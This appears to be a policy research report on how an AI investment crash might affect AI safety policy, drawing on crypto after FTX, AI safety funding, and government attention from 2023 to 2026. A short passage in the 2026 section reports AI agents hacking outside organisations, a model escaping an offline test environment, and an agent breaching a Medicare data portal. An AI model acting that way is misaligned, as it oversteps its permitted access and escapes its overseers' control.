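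Fairshake's candidates had won 29 of the 34 races it had spent money on, with several not yet called when Lang and Price wrote. But many of those races were easy. Of the six House candidates on whom it spent at least $1 million, three had won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI committees, which together had spent $250 million, put most of their money in competitive races into losing candidates. By 19 November crypto lobbyists were trying to repair relations with Democrats and meeting a lot of resentment, according to Politico's reporting in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026).

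The SEC has kept loosening its rules without Congress. In August 2026 it proposed two exemptions from registration for token issuers, plus a safe harbour that would keep some tokens from counting as securities (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). The proposal would also override some state authority, and the SEC issued it without the usual open meeting (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*). A future SEC could reverse such rules, though that would take longer than dropping a lawsuit.

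### Did the crash open only a short period for strict rules?

In the United States, enforcement against crypto companies tightened after FTX collapsed and then eased. The SEC sued Coinbase seven months after FTX's bankruptcy and dropped the case 27 months after the bankruptcy. Congress passed no strict law in that time. This resembles Coffee's sine curve, but the reversal came much faster than it did for Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress first significantly weakened eight years after passing it. This is at least partly because weakening Sarbanes-Oxley took a vote in Congress, whereas new SEC leadership could withdraw a lawsuit on its own.

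The crash explains only some of the crackdown. Gary Gensler, who headed the SEC from April 2021, compared crypto to the Wild West that August, while prices were still high, and he might well have sued the exchanges even if FTX had not collapsed. Two court rulings in 2023 and a later change of president contributed to the reversal, as did the recovery in prices. A judge ruled that Ripple's sales of tokens on exchanges had not broken securities law, and an appeals court threw out the SEC's refusal to allow a bitcoin fund.

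Party alone can't explain it either, since Trump's own appointee ran the SEC during the first crackdown, from 2018 to 2020. After that crackdown, the industry became a large donor and Trump's family went into the crypto business.

Crypto's victims also put up less resistance to looser regulation than Enron's had. A pensioner who lost money on Enron shares had nothing to gain from lenient treatment of the company's auditors. Many people who lost money on crypto in 2022 still owned some, so they gained when prices rose and regulation loosened. Many owners of AI shares would be in the same position after a crash.

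Europe kept its crypto law, MiCA, through the market's recovery, while the American lawsuits didn't last. MiCA took full effect in December 2024, the month bitcoin first passed $100,000. National regulators don't all apply it equally well, and in July 2025 the EU's markets authority criticised how Malta had licensed one company. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving that authority more direct power over crypto companies.

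An AI industry that recovered from a crash could likewise undo measures that regulators took while it was weak, especially those not backed by a new statute. A three-year forecast shouldn't assume that stricter regulation in the first year will last into the third. The comparison is imperfect, because crypto companies cared about one policy and spent nearly all their political money on it, whereas large AI companies also want things from government on chips, electricity, copyright and defence. The biggest AI companies could also stay rich throughout a crash, so regulators may never get a period of weakness to use.

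Falling prices don't reliably bring strict rules. On 4 November 2026 bitcoin traded a little above $80,000, more than a third below its October 2025 high, and the SEC was still easing its rules for crypto. The next change in policy is more likely to come from the Democrats' victory than from the fall in prices.

### What the FTX Future Fund had promised

Bankman-Fried also belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

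The Future Fund was designed to move quickly. Its goal for 2022, according to its first update, was "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". One test was an open call for applications. Another was regranting, in which the fund gave outside experts a budget and let them recommend grants. Many regrants were small. The data file *ftx grants* lists $250,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to repeat a well-known survey of AI researchers, $95,000 to help set up Apart Research, a new organisation, and $50,000 towards a student's master's degree.

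Reported totals differ because they cover different things. The first two figures below come from Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* and the next two from ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). The last is a *New York Times* figure in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $132 million | 262 grants for all causes in the fund's first four months |
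| About $32 million | The part of that for AI safety research |
| Over $160 million | Grants and investments that the fund's staff had committed by 1 September 2022 |
| Over $210 million | The same, plus commitments by regrantors |
| Over $530 million | Gifts, promises and investments from FTX and its associates to more than 70 AI-related organisations |

About a quarter of the early money was therefore for AI safety. The $530 million figure is far larger than the actual loss, because Bankman-Fried's companies spent about $500 million of it on shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The remaining $30 million or so is close to Longterm Wiki's figure. Anthropic kept the money, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay customers.

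Thirty-two million dollars was still a lot for AI safety in 2022, when donors probably gave the whole field around $100 million a year. Bankman-Fried also planned to give much more, if he meant what he said about a billion dollars.

### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy. In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), they said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the businesses that had paid for the grants, as The Block reported in *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they expected the fund not to honour many of its grant commitments.

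Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the unpaid grants. Longterm Wiki puts it at about $160 million, but ChainCatcher gives the same figure for everything the staff had committed by September, and the fund had certainly paid some of that. The unpaid total was probably well below $160 million.

People who had already received their money might have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets administrators reclaim some payments a company made in the two years before it failed, if the company was insolvent or meant to cheat its creditors. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within those two years. A recipient has a defence if it gave fair value in return, but a charity has usually given the donor nothing.

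The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations. It agreed in late 2023 to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, volunteered within weeks of the bankruptcy to return a $1.25 million grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. In October 2023 the administrators went to court for records about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received from FTX.

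Grantees therefore couldn't safely spend money they already had, and some probably held cash in reserve for a year or more while lawyers argued. Totals of unpaid grants don't include the money held back this way.

### Who survived

The Center for AI Safety did well after FTX's bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was the largest donor to AI safety. The grant was nearly as large as FTX's, though nothing in the record indicates that it was meant as a replacement. Six months later the center published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, and in 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored a California AI safety bill. The Alignment Research Center also did well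 after returning its FTX grant, and its model-testing team became the nonprofit METR.

Smaller projects had mixed results. Apart Research got started, and AI Impacts published a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers, in January 2024. Ought, a nonprofit that the fund had awarded $5 million, turned its research assistant Elicit into a company and found investors. The fund's essay contest about the future of AI, with prizes of up to $1.5 million, ended when the fund did. Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest with prizes totaling $225,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, closed a shared office for researchers in Berkeley in March 2023, partly because of its cost and partly because Lightcone's leaders had come to doubt its value.

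No prominent AI safety organisation seems to have closed because of FTX's collapse alone. The collapse probably hurt individuals and new groups most, including some people who had left jobs or started courses because they had been promised grants. A count of surviving organisations would leave out most of them, just as counts of federal agencies leave out the small and short-lived ones.

The political damage is harder to judge. By May 2022 a super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried had spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI policy researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost his primary. That kind of support ended when FTX collapsed, and critics of AI safety gained an easy way to discredit people who had taken the money. The scandal may have reduced the field's influence, but it didn't stop governments from listening. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy,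 and within a year several governments were asking these same organisations for advice.

### When donors lose money together

AI safety had very few large donors in 2022, so the collapse of one, FTX, affected the whole field. Open Philanthropy, the other big donor, was also having a bad year. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by about 64% during 2022. In November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective to be.

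Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose one donor provides a quarter of a field's money and disappears. If everyone else gives the same as before, the field loses 25%. If the others own similar shares and cut their giving by 40%, the field loses

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

or 55%, more than twice as much. It also loses the donors who would have rescued the first one's grantees.

AI safety survived 2022 mainly because its largest donor could still fund it. Meta's shares then nearly tripled in 2023, and ChatGPT brought in new money and attention. Funding would be harder to sustain after a collapse in AI shares, because donors whose wealth is in AI companies would lose money at the same time, and no equivalent of ChatGPT could be expected soon afterwards.

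In other ways FTX's collapse was worse than an ordinary crash would be, because its money disappeared within days and part of what it had already given had to be returned. A donor whose shares fall by half can still sell some of them to keep its promises, and no bankruptcy court asks its grantees for refunds. A foundation that has already sold its shares and put the money in bonds might not need to cut its grants at all. The repayment problem would return only if an AI company that had funded safety work went bankrupt. A grantee can't do much about a repayment demand once it has spent the money, but it can ask beforehand how much of a donor's wealth is in AI shares and keep enough in reserve to survive a year without that donor's grants.

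## Did attention to AI safety follow the money? 2023 to mid-2026

Governments' interest in AI safety did not grow steadily with investment in AI. The largest cloud companies raised their spending almost without a break from mid-2023 to mid-2026, but governments' interest surged in 2023, started to fade in 2024 and came back in the spring of 2026. This suggests that investors' excitement about AI was not the main reason politicians cared about AI safety.

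### Spending and worry, half-year by half-year

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Attention can change a lot within a year, so the table below splits these totals into halves. The split relies on a growth rate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It found that spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, or about 31% every six months. If growth was steady, the first half of each year accounts for

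1 / (1 + 1.31) = 0.43

or 43% of the year's total. For 2026, Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported that four companies had spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter. Doubling that gives a minimum for the half-year, unless spending fell in the second quarter.

The measure of worry is a repeated poll. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two results for 2025.

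| Half-year | Cloud companies' capital spending (estimates) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $65 billion | 46% (April) | |
| Late 2023 | $90 billion | 43% (November) | Bletchley summit, two safety institutes |
| Early 2024 | $105 billion | – | Seoul summit |
| Late 2024 | $135 billion | 36% (November–December) | Veto of SB 1047 |
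| Early 2025 | $180 billion | 37% (March), 43% (June) | Paris summit, institutes renamed |
| Late 2025 | $235 billion | – | GPT-5 |
| Early 2026 | At least $260 billion | – | Anthropic's warning about Mythos |

Between early 2023 and late 2024, spending roughly doubled while concern fell by ten points. By June 2025, concern had regained more than half of those points. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the ten-point drop is probably real, but a change of two or three points would mean little. YouGov also seems to have asked the 2023 questions on their own and the later ones as part of longer surveys, which can affect the answers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned in early 2026, but that question was about "a technology" ending the human race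 instead of AI, so the figure is not in the table.

Broader measures of attention to AI hardly fell, even when politicians were losing interest in its worst dangers. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, fell to 50% by 2025 and returned to 52% in June 2026. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles about AI risks grew from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022. Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). But an article or a speech about AI can concern jobs, copyright or a company's profits rather than those dangers.

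Congress's attention to AI came before the spending boom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The cloud companies' capital spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. ChatGPT probably caused both the political interest and the spending boom, with the spending coming later because companies need time to order chips and build data centres.

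### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had created earlier that year with £100 million. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

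Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. A small bipartisan group of senators was also holding private forums with experts. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that one of the last, in December, covered "doomsday scenarios", and that the Republican Mike Rounds said afterwards that the group had "five or six" bills in mind.

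At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks defining what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Several more governments pledged to set up institutes of their own.

### The decline began before the election

In the same month as the Seoul summit, the Senate's forums produced a policy road map that left legislation to the ordinary committees. The road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risks, those that could destroy humanity, just once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

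California came closer to passing a law. Its legislature approved SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by size when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

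Newsom then commissioned a report from experts, who warned in June 2025 of possible "irreversible harms". Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It is weaker than SB 1047 would have been.

Newsom reversed himself on AI without any crash, and just as quickly as he had on licensing crypto companies after FTX collapsed. The crypto reversal is therefore weaker evidence that a crash changes policy than it first appears. He may simply prefer the second version of a controversial bill.

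President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later the third summit opened in Paris under a different name, the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone uses his remark in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* to illustrate how far interest had fallen. The United States and Britain both declined to sign a declaration that 60 countries supported. The British government complained partly that the text did too little about national security, so its refusal doesn't simply show declining interest. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

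The public grew more worried over these same months. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz heard almost no mention of catastrophic risks at a Senate hearing in May 2025, which he described in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz wants stricter AI policy and isn't a neutral observer, but the hearing shows that a count of witnesses is a poor measure of attention to safety. The share of witnesses who came from companies also rose, from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025.

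### Did the institutes change more than their names?

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or free speech. The institute kept its staff and went on testing models. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, which is central to the original idea of AI safety. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was maintenance.

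The American case is harder to classify. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed inside NIST and remained the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. But it gained the job of resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies, and it paid more attention to foreign competitors. In September 2025, for instance, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tested as less capable and less secure than American ones.

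A researcher following Peters and Hogwood could reasonably classify this as a succession. The survival of both institutes is more impressive because their legal basis is weak, though that weakness could still matter in a crash.

The clearest loss of the period was the duty to report on large training runs, which ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Nothing replaced it, so the government lost a source of information about the most powerful models. This loss doesn't appear in a count of organisations because no office closed. It resulted from an election and happened during a boom in AI investment.

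### August 2025 and the disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. For two years people had used the name as shorthand for the next great leap in AI, and many users were disappointed. Some disliked its colder manner so much that OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had botched the launch but predicted that it would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Investment continued, but this was the closest the period came to a general loss of faith in AI progress.

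Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed the post and carried its text in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). According to Sacks, pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave every rival far behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and each model was developing its own strengths. Sacks accepted that progress was strong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

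His evidence counts against the idea that one company's model was about to leave all its competitors far behind, but it has little bearing on dangers that don't depend on such a lead. If five companies have models that could help somebody build a weapon, preventing misuse is harder than if only one does, and close competition gives each of them a reason to rush its testing.

Some of the disappointment came from the name. OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, including o3 in April 2025, so GPT-5 was a modest step up from what people already had. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by calling o3 GPT-5. METR, the nonprofit that tests models, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. For o3, the task length was about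 an hour and a half. Progress hadn't slowed, but many people believed it had, and the attention route depends on what people believe.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, expected policymakers to pick up the story of a slowdown and to see less urgency in preparing for very powerful AI. If that happened, it left little trace in policy:

- **September 2025:** Congress held four AI hearings in a single week. One dealt with overriding state AI laws, and the Republicans' witnesses argued that states would stifle innovation, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 the following Monday.
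- **October 2025:** Members of both parties were still proposing safety bills, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported.
- **November 2025:** The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, but European companies had been asking for a delay since before GPT-5 came out.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signed a safety law for large developers. Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

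If GPT-5 affected policy, it most likely did so through Trump's December order, since Sacks was a leading supporter of limits on state laws. But the administration already wanted those limits before GPT-5 gave opponents of regulation a new argument for them. A spending bill had included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation until the Senate removed it on 1 July, and the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July proposed considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money.

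It may also have discouraged some people from proposing rules, an effect that wouldn't appear in any list of laws and hearings. Newer models soon made talk of a plateau look premature, so the August 2025 episode was too brief to show what a year or two of disappointment would do.

### Attention returns in 2026

Few members of Congress had said much about very powerful AI before 2026. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, to search for every member's public statements, and another model to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. Such scores are noisy, and politicians' public statements can differ from their beliefs and votes, but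 both figures suggest that attention started low.

Stronger models changed this first. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. On the same day, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). That month a House subcommittee held a roundtable at which members described their fears about AI. These ranged from pornographic fakes to models that might refuse to help the military kill, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the office of Rep. Min, who attended. In June the White House began to intervene in the release of the most advanced models.

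Then there were incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In the summer OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models under test had hacked other organisations. One of OpenAI's models reportedly used an unknown security flaw to escape a test environment that was meant to have no internet access. The best-known breach was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) demanded immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require a way to shut models down.

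An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach therefore can't explain why attention to AI safety returned in the spring and summer, though it helped sustain that attention in the autumn. A company that controls when it discloses an incident has some control over when politicians start to worry.

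Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank on extreme risks, had suggested that a startling new ability or a prominent failure might revive political interest, and advised people to have proposals ready for that moment. In 2026 Congress had plenty of proposals but didn't pass them. By late September the Trahan–Obernolte bill and dozens of others were stuck, and Lieu hadn't found enough support for his. But IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that OpenAI was now lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements.

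Voters weren't putting much pressure on Congress either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a June poll in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% held the first view without making AI a priority. About one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore prioritized AI, hardly a larger share than among other voters. Rounding makes the comparison crude, but this belief seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

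Concern had also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If that gap lasts, whether safety policy survives a crash will depend even more on which party is in power.

### Elections, China and falling share prices

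The table can't show what happens to attention when AI investment collapses, because investment never collapsed. Capital spending fell only in 2023, by about 3%, when many things besides AI affected it. It then rose so steadily that almost anything else could seem unrelated to it.

Share prices provide a slightly better test, because they did fall. The Nasdaq lost about 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, a correction by the definition used here. YouGov's measure of concern was 36% before the fall, 37% in the middle of it and 43% in June, after the index had recovered most of its losses. Public worry about AI evidently survived that correction. But the fall lasted only a few months, and the worst of it was caused by Trump's tariffs, which gave people no reason to change their minds about AI.

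Part of the fall did concern AI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because DeepSeek had shown that it could build a strong model cheaply. The Paris summit began two weeks later. Many politicians concluded that the United States had to work harder to stay ahead of China, rather than that dangerous abilities would now spread faster. The effect of an AI share crash on safety policy may likewise depend more on what people think caused the crash than on its size.

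Competition with China and changes of government, which Whittlestone lists among the possible causes, explain much of the decline in attention. They don't explain all of it, because the Senate's road map and Newsom's veto came before Trump's election and DeepSeek's breakthrough. Newsom is a Democrat, and Democrats led the work on the road map. Rising investment may also have worked against safety rules by giving AI companies more money for lobbying and governments more growth to lose. If so, a crash would remove some of the opposition to those rules.

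The strongest lesson from this period is that AI safety policy can lose ground without a crash. Between May 2024 and June 2025, while investment soared, the AI summits and two institutes dropped "safety" from their names, California's strictest AI safety bill failed, and a federal reporting duty ended. Had AI shares crashed in early 2024, many people would have blamed the crash for all of these setbacks.

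## The arguments about what an AI crash would do to safety policy, 2024 to 2026

People have argued since at least 2024 about what a crash would do to AI safety policy. Some think it would discredit the policy, some see a chance to pass strict rules, and some expect politicians to turn to bailouts and jobs instead. Others argue that AI would be just as dangerous after a crash. More than one of these views can be true, because politicians could easily ignore a danger that still existed.

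### Would a crash discredit the experts?

Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, an essay from soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that AI policy is more exposed to a crash than any market is. Leicht writes about AI policy and expects AI to change the world soon. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A crash can come even if AI succeeds. Investors can't buy a share in "AI being important", only in things connected with it, and some of those bets conflict. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, the data centres that other countries are building for themselves will lose money.
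2. Experts on advanced AI earned politicians' trust by predicting, correctly, that it would improve faster than most people expected.
3. Politicians would take falling prices as a sign that the experts had been wrong. They keep old memos and meeting notes, so they can check who predicted what.
4. Safety policy has no political home to protect it. Many people on the right dislike regulation, while many on the left distrust predictions of rapid progress because they associate them with Silicon Valley.
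5. Populists would fill the gap with crackdowns on technology companies, and would dismiss what the experts said about AI's effects.

Leicht thinks it is too late for the experts to hedge. Some have already qualified their predictions, but sceptics treat each qualification as more evidence that a crash is coming. He says that after a crash, people whose reputations rest on very fast progress should "go into hiding a little bit" and return when interest revives. They could explain that they had predicted a technical trend and not a share price, which might be true, but it would remind everyone of the embarrassment. He isn't sure any of this will happen. He thinks a small crash might even help by separating policy from product launches, since some of the biggest risks come from models that companies use internally.

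So far, politicians haven't reacted to disappointment as Leicht feared. The poor reception of GPT-5 had little visible effect on policy. Leicht could fairly reply that nobody lost their savings over GPT-5, and investment kept growing throughout, so the episode is weak evidence of how politicians would respond to a large fall in prices. By the summer of 2026, though, the argument for safety rules depended less on forecasts, because AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems.

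His fear of populists is harder to defend. He cites the Senate's July 2025 vote to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as one example of populism, but that vote left California and New York free to pass safety laws later that year. Populists may care more about jobs and children than about catastrophic risk, but they can still help protect safety laws.

If a safety law came up for a vote while its supporters were following Leicht's advice to stay quiet, legislators would hear only from its opponents. The advice makes sense for somebody famous for a bold forecast, but much less for an official defending a rule on incident reports, which is useful however fast AI improves.

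### Would a crash give critics a chance to restrict AI companies?

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post from the spring of 2025, argued that critics could use a crash to win restrictions that AI companies would have blocked in better times. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing at least $5 billion a year at the time, and cheap competitors threatened to take their users. The post predicted that the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. Executives would then be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste.

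The author doesn't expect the AI safety movement to lead this campaign. Its strategy of advising companies and governments from the inside was already failing, and warnings about powerful AI would sound ridiculous once AI companies couldn't pay their bills. The movement also has little experience of civil disobedience and few people who can build alliances between groups that normally oppose each other. The post therefore recommends funding a separate movement. Leicht also thinks safety experts would lose credibility, but wants them to wait, while the author wants other people to act in the meantime.

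The post argues against waiting for an accident, although one would give the public a more direct reason to want rules. An accident might kill many people, and models capable of causing it would already be changing the world in ways that are hard to prepare for. The companies might also raise more money by promising a safer version. And governments don't always respond sensibly to disasters. The post points out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued even after people suspected it of having caused a catastrophe.

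Readers raised several good objections in the comments:

- **Buyers:** A larger company would take over a failed developer. Microsoft might absorb OpenAI, for instance, and Google has plenty of money of its own.
- **Users:** People would keep using AI, and whichever product was most popular would look like the winner.
- **Anger:** Only investors would be outraged, and they knew the risks.

The author replied that one large failure would make investors doubt the whole industry, and that users might switch to cheaper products in a recession. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by fake pornography were also already angry with AI companies. The reader who had raised most of these objections eventually put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

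The point about buyers is the strongest, because a developer that became part of Microsoft would gain Microsoft's lobbyists. Large, established companies could still afford to campaign after the dot-com crash. The point about anger is the weakest, because far more Americans own shares now than in 1929, about 60% compared with 10%, according to Matthew Scherer's May 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. OpenAI and Anthropic also both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. Going public would give them far more shareholders who could lose money in a crash.

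Another reader complained that the post didn't say what anyone should do with the opportunity. The author promised that a plan from experienced organisers would come later. The lack of a plan is a serious gap, because the crypto industry's quick recovery suggests that critics might have only a year or two to act. A movement that waited until after a crash to start drafting its demands could easily miss its chance.

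### Cheap computing after a crash

The post's author found one more objection persuasive. AI companies can quickly cut what they spend on training and research, but the data centres that run finished models cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves. If demand fell short, cloud companies would have too many chips and have to rent them out cheaply. The cloud companies would suffer, but any developer that rented from them would save money. A crash might therefore restrain AI development less than the fall in share prices suggested.

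How long this surplus lasted would depend on how long the chips stayed useful. Scherer reports that big technology companies replace their AI chips every two or three years, although they assume five or six in their accounts. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer contrasts the chips with the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom, which stay useful for decades and could still earn money after their owners went bust.

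*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $224 billion in 2024 and $379 billion in 2025, with about $700 billion expected in 2026. The table assumes that spending peaks in 2026 and that equipment lasts three years. It gives a rough estimate of how much equipment would still be in use if yearly spending then fell by 30%, the minimum for a collapse as defined here, or by 70%, and stayed at the lower level.

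| Time | Spending falls by 30% | Spending falls by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| End of the peak year | $1.30 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
| One year later | $1.57 trillion | $1.29 trillion |
| Two years later | $1.68 trillion | $1.12 trillion |
| Three years later | $1.47 trillion | $0.63 trillion |

If spending fell 30%, these companies would still have more equipment three years later than at the peak, because they would be replacing equipment from earlier years, when they bought less. A 70% fall would barely change the total in the first year but would halve it by the third. The figures include buildings and Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on computing, but newer chips do more work per dollar.

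Developers need more than computing; they also have to pay researchers. Another reader described how a crash could deepen, with slow progress driving investors away, companies cutting costs, and progress slowing further. A surplus of chips would make a complete halt unlikely but wouldn't guarantee rapid progress.

The surplus could make some safety problems worse. One concern in the post was that researchers who no longer had to ship products would experiment and find more efficient designs. More small developers could also afford large models, which would give regulators more companies to watch. A rule based on the cost of training, such as the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, would cover fewer models as prices fell. A rule based on the amount of computing used, like the main threshold for the largest models in the EU AI Act, would not have that problem. Cheap computing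 would also help safety researchers, since many outside the big companies can't afford large experiments.

### Would politicians turn to bailouts, jobs and market structure?

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wrote *After the AI Crash* to propose legislation that Congress could pass after a crash. He starts with the gap between spending and revenue. J.P. Morgan analysts expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $17 billion in 2025, though both have grown quickly since. Chip and cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers that buy from them, so one company's trouble could spread to the others.

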